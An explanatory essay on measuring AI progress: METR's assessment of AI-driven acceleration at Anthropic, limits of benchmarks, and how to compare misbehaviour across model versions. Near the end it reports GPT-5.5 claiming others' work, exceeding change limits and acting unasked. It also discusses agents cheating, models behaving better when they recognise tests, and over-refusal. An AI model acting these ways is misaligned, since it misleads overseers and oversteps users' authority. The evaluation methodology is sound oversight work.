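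The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that it leaves out the choice of models, and that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. According to METR, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem of unequal intervals, since the same test results can show a near-tripling of the growth rate or almost no change.

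METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks.

The finding seems to have surprised METR, whose researchers had expected a clear acceleration to be difficult because new ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's change of view is a modest reason to trust the conclusion, because it makes confirmation bias less likely.

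### The effect of unreleased models

Three of the most important data points come from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames in the report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

Mowshowitz explains that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to maintain and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

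After a one-off jump, the ratio should fall as more ordinary models arrive, as it did in the previous section's example. Anthropic's ratio rose instead. That rise is probably the best public evidence that growth really sped up, although it rests on internal scores and a handful of models.

METR needs a date to place an unreleased model on the timeline. Brinsa describes using the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which is closer than the release date to when Anthropic reached a given level. But the older models need comparable dates too. Suppose a developer improves by 7 points every six months and always waits two months before releasing a model. If analysts date the last public model by its release and the next one by its internal availability, the two will appear only four months apart. The measured rate will be 21 points a year instead of 14, giving a slope ratio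 of 1.5 even though the developer's pace hasn't changed.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A slope ratio gives no information about cause. Anthropic could have improved its models faster by hiring more researchers, buying more computing power, finding an unusually good idea or using AI in its research. Only the last clearly creates the feedback the threshold is meant to detect.

METR had the data to test directly whether faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration, and was confident that it had not. It found no equally direct way to separate the other causes, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

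Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If "80% of the acceleration" means 80% of this increase, AI contributed 0.72 and other factors 0.18. With AI's contribution alone, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.7 times its old rate. That is less than a doubling, but the policy's test is only whether AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of one.

The interviews give some idea of how AI could have this effect. Brinsa describes a researcher who used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. The researcher said AI assistance had led the team to try far more experiments. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so 80% is best read as METR's informed guess.

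Surveys gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them. In May, it had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions.

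Even accurate answers would not translate directly into faster progress, because some parts of research don't speed up. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast. The company may gain less than that, because quick experiments can still have to wait for the same computers.

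Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried instead to use code output to estimate the gain. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this number into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI systems write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is only fourfold. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

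All this evidence supports the view that AI contributed a lot, but the polls and the code count measure researchers' productivity, which Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes from the pace of progress. That makes them much less useful for deciding whether AI contributed 50% or 80%.

### Reasons the figure may be too high or too low

In the summary of its assessment, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR gives three reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI in Anthropic's research. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be faster than in other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

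The slow baseline could inflate the ratio considerably. If Anthropic's normal growth rate was 20% higher than its rate in the baseline period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6 with no change in the recent scores. Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI on the public index in August 2025, which gives some reason to suspect that its baseline was unusually slow. Some of its later growth may also have been catching up, which would have little to do with AI doing research.

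On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which an average since October 2025 would partly hide. Further automation of research could speed up progress again. METR also found evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the index may either overstate or understate progress in practical work.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster growth, plausibly at 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, doesn't determine how the rate itself will change, so the data are a weak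 basis for such a precise forecast.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR still agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

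Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a firmer conclusion from the later evidence. After reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The AECI estimate alone doesn't establish this. If we treat METR's 95% interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 is about 40%. That figure doesn't account for the choice of baseline or scale. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR had found that growth was already close to double and saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. Cotra's conclusion is therefore easier to defend as a reading of the policy than as an inference from the benchmark scores.

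Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure precisely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the full statement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis and its position relative to the threshold.

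Anthropic's position then changed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its risks to investors in filings that Zinner compares:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to recognise one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
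| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (system card) |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the filing of 10 November covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based its decision on forecasts for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on the performance of current models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* likewise describes the change as a reassessment of future risk, with no sign that Anthropic had built a system able to improve itself autonomously.

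Acting on expectations has an advantage because a measured growth rate is always out of date. Suppose growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and evaluators need six months of new results to be confident of the change. By then, models will have gained 15 points instead of the planned 7.5. A developer that waits for proof will have lost much of its time to prepare.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check even less. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. In the filing, it did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic could have made the same decision earlier or later, and no outsider could have shown that the decision was wrong.

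### What the threshold sets in motion

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop or slow down. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue unintended goals, and externally reviewed risk reports. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

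How certain a developer should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that growth has really doubled, acting is worthwhile when

p × cost of missing a real doubling > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If there is roughly a 40% chance that the growth rate has really doubled, as METR's interval implies, a developer should act when missing a real doubling would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. An uncertain slope ratio is enough to justify extra monitoring and security research, which are useful even if growth turns out to be normal. It is much weaker support for a costly measure such as halting development for a year, and anyone proposing one would also need to show how close the models were to a dangerous level.

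In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back if something seems wrong. A slower rate gives developers more time for this work but doesn't ensure that they do it.

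An agreement to slow down would also need a way to verify each company's growth rate. METR's assessment took eleven weeks of privileged access to one company and still left a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. A company that promised to halve its growth rate could appear to have kept or broken that promise depending on the baseline and the scale. Regulators could more easily check a limit on capability itself, such as a rule against deploying a model that passes a specified test of dangerous capability. This would require a sound test that they can run on unreleased models.

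## Whether capability trends track what matters for safety

A developer that strengthens its safeguards because an index is rising faster assumes that the index tracks something beyond benchmark results. Testing specialists treat this as a question of validity, which is whether a score supports the inference someone draws from it. A test can be valid for one purpose but not another. A written driving exam, for example, is good evidence that people know the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park.

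It is harder to infer how much models have improved than to infer which model is better. Suppose models that score 50% on a coding benchmark complete 30% of the tasks engineers give them, and models that score 70% complete 50%. If the next generation scores 90%, we might expect it to complete 70%. But if its developer trained it on tasks that resemble the benchmark, it may complete only 55%. The benchmark would still rank the new model correctly, but it would show a gain of 20 points when the gain on engineers' tasks was 5.

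### From benchmark scores to research work

Some of the best evidence about real work comes from AI companies' records of their own researchers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how often coding agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

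OpenAI had described its method in the first report of the series, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers requested, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rate if agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

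OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This could matter a lot because success varies widely between types of work.

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
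| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of their requests, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That 21-point rise is almost as large as the gain OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. The bias could also go the other way, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and harder requests would hide some of the agents' progress.

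### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, which published similar data for a single period. The 80% time horizon that Naam derives from capability-index scores is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

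A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months both on benchmarks and at work, performance at work lags benchmark performance by about 20 months, but benchmarks still give the correct growth rate. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

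We can roughly check this with the success rates in OpenAI's two time bands. If we treat the bands as single task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and draw METR's logistic curve through them, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
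| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. As a rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five points, so it should double about every 3.7 months. Time horizons on real work lagged moderately behind that prediction at 50% success and far behind it at 80%.

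The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. They are also sensitive to requests that would fail however capable the model was, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or a tool broke. If 15% of requests failed for such reasons, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's for GPT-5, this would make the 80% horizon between five and six times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.6 times shorter. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such failures and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. Even so, the 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparing growth.

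Part of the gap may also come from how the two sides count hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

Several capability trends agree, which is a reason to trust them. Richard Hanania, who takes up Naam's argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic called Mouthy Infidel, who points out that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. The growth is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark. Their agreement is weaker evidence about real work, since these measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers and could all overstate progress in the same way.

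According to METR researchers quoted by Witkin, METR's tasks differ from real ones in several ways, including automatic scoring, few limits on resources, little punishment for mistakes, and no other agents to work with or compete against. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that benchmark developers mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Benchmarks built this way probably leave out work on which progress is slow. METR also found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

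### Open-ended research

Performance on work without a clear right answer is the hardest to infer from benchmarks. In METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test by a team based at Princeton. The researchers gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

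The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised their work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the reviewers' preferences don't easily explain the agents' failures to use their budget or return to better ideas.

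OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Together with the rising success rates, this is fairly good evidence that benchmark growth reflects real improvement on well-defined research tasks. The evidence for how large that improvement is remains weak, because the measured size depends on the task mix, the estimated hours and the chosen success rate. For open-ended research, there is little reason to expect progress to match the benchmark trend.

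### From a general index to a particular danger

The ECI combines many skills, while a cyberattack or a biological weapon requires specific ones. Models usually improve at many skills together, so a higher ECI score is a reason to expect higher scores on tests of dangerous skills. But these scores may rise at different rates, and even a test of a dangerous skill may be a poor measure of real-world danger.

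Cybersecurity results for GPT-5.5 illustrate both problems. The model almost always succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's longest narrow cyber tasks. According to Towards AI's *TAI #202*, it completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to an attack with many steps. If an attack had 32 independent steps and all of them had to succeed, a model that succeeded at 93% of steps would complete the attack about 10% of the time, and a model that succeeded at 98% would complete it 52% of the time. This calculation is rough, because real agents can retry steps and recover from mistakes, but it shows how steady progress on short tasks could produce a sudden rise in the success of whole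 attacks.

GPT-5.5 passed 93.33% of OpenAI's own cyber tests, up from 73.33% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one generation earlier. These percentages match 14 and 11 passes out of 15. If there were only 15 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed just three more, which is too few to tell whether cyber skill was growing faster than general capability. The UK institute's narrow tests can't show this either, because they are too easy for the best models.

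### What the novice trial measured

In biology, safety often depends on whether a model helps a person do something they otherwise couldn't. A model's score on written questions is only indirect evidence of this, because laboratory work also depends on practical skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Random assignment makes this much better evidence about the models' effect on people than any benchmark score.

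The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. Suppose it had two equal groups and 10% of unaided novices would finish. If AI help doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

The models are also old by now, so the trial can't show how much current ones would help. Evaluators would have to repeat it to find out, and by the time they finished, developers would probably have released another generation. If the result stayed the same with newer models, that would be a strong reason not to infer practical danger from general scores. A clear improvement would suggest that the earlier models were not yet capable enough to help novices.

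### Lowering one skill on purpose

A developer can also change a dangerous skill separately from a model's other skills. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

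Removing attack material doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still scored 81%, up 48 points from the previous model's 33%. The removal reduced the gain by about a sixth, or about a quarter measured in log-odds. General programming ability probably provides much of the skill needed for hacking, so removing attack material can reduce hacking ability without eliminating it. Anyone who can download a model and train it further may also be able to restore some of what the developer removed.

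The reverse is just as possible. If a developer trained a model heavily on security work, its hacking ability could rise quickly while its score on a general index barely moved. Anyone watching only that index would miss the increase.

A rise in the ECI is therefore a good reason to repeat tests for specific dangers, but a weak basis for predicting how a particular model will perform on them. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index is a more direct measure of danger. Realistic attack simulations and trials with people are more direct still, although they are slow and usually small.

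### When safety scores follow capability

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test for things like bias, privacy violations and refusal of harmful requests. A higher score for a new generation is weaker evidence that the developer has made it safer if any more capable model would have scored higher.

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined this problem more broadly, using 53 models from 31 families and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and applied two standard checks:

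- **Convergence.** Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly.
- **Discrimination.** Tests of different concepts should agree less than tests of the same one.

After the researchers excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer format, many safety tests failed these checks. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others in their own group, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another.

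BBQ, a popular test of bias, asks questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together, a man and a woman, is strong, when the text gives no information about their strength. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks the man may be biased, but it may also reason poorly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that developers report for commercial models.

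Suppose that across existing models, a safety score rises by 2 points for every ECI point. A new generation gains 10 ECI points, so we would expect its safety score to rise by 20. If it rises by only 12, the launch table will show a clear improvement, even though the model scores 8 points lower than we would expect for its capability.

Subtracting the expected gain estimates what the developer's safety work added. But the 12-point improvement may be real. If a more capable model gives fewer biased answers because it misreads fewer questions, its users still benefit. The subtraction matters most when someone uses the score as evidence that safety methods are keeping up with capability, or that the model will behave well in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

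Safety tests can agree only weakly with each other and still be good tests. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb and refusing to insult someone may require different training, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Desai and colleagues therefore treat low correlations as a reason to look more closely. Their results were similar for models from before and after October 2024, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one generation.

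Some safety tests measure something other than capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal, and over-refusal scores were only weakly related to capability scores. A developer could raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests by making it more cautious about everything, so readers also need the over-refusal score to tell whether the model's judgement has improved.

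Growth in work on safety is easier to measure than growth in safety. OpenAI recorded 77% more work on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because it hired more people and reassigned others from different projects. This increase doesn't show how much safer its models became. OpenAI wrote in its September report that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities.

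### Comparing misbehaviour between versions

A more direct approach is to count how often each version misbehaves. Towards AI reports that OpenAI found slightly more low-severity misalignment in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 Thinking when the models worked as coding agents. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

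A fair comparison of misbehavior rates requires the same scenarios, tools, instructions and time limits for both versions. A developer can raise or lower the rate just by changing how tempting the scenarios are. Even under matched conditions, a more capable model may have more chances to misbehave. Suppose an agent can cheat only after it has completed the first half of a task. The old version gets that far in 20% of runs and the new one in 80%, and each cheats in 10% of the runs where it can. The share of runs with cheating rises from 2% to 8%, although the new version is no more inclined to cheat when it has the chance.

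Evaluators should therefore report misbehaviour both per run and per opportunity. The per-run rate matters for the risk to a company that deploys the agent, because the company has to deal with four times as many incidents. The per-opportunity rate is better evidence of whether training changed the model's tendencies.

The judge also has to stay the same from one model generation to the next. Desai and colleagues found that whether benchmarks used an AI judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they tested the same concept. A change of judge can therefore look like a change in the models, unless the new judge also scores the old model's transcripts.

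The same judge can still make different mistakes on different versions. If *m* is the true rate of misbehaviour, *s* the share of bad runs that the judge catches and *f* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × m + f × (1 − m)

Suppose both versions misbehave in 5% of runs and the judge wrongly flags 2% of good runs. If the judge catches 80% of the old version's misbehaviour, the measured rate is 5.9%. If the new version's misbehaviour is subtler and the judge catches only 40%, the measured rate falls to 3.9%. People who know what to look for need to check a sample of runs from each version, including runs the judge did not flag.

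The hardest condition to meet is that both versions treat the test as real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If *r* is the share of scenarios it recognises, then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 1% of the test scenarios they recognise as tests and in 10% of the others. If the old version recognises 20% of the scenarios and the new one 70%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 3.7%. An evaluator would report that misbehaviour had more than halved, although only the model's ability to spot tests had improved.

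Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test can help, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Scenarios built from records of real use are harder to recognise as tests. If the new version also misbehaves less in these scenarios, and in later monitoring of actual use, the evidence that it has improved is much stronger.

Measuring changes in rare misbehaviour also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its rate from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators need about 4,700 independent runs of each model version. As with METR's tasks, repeating a few dozen scenarios hundreds of times does not replace testing new ones.
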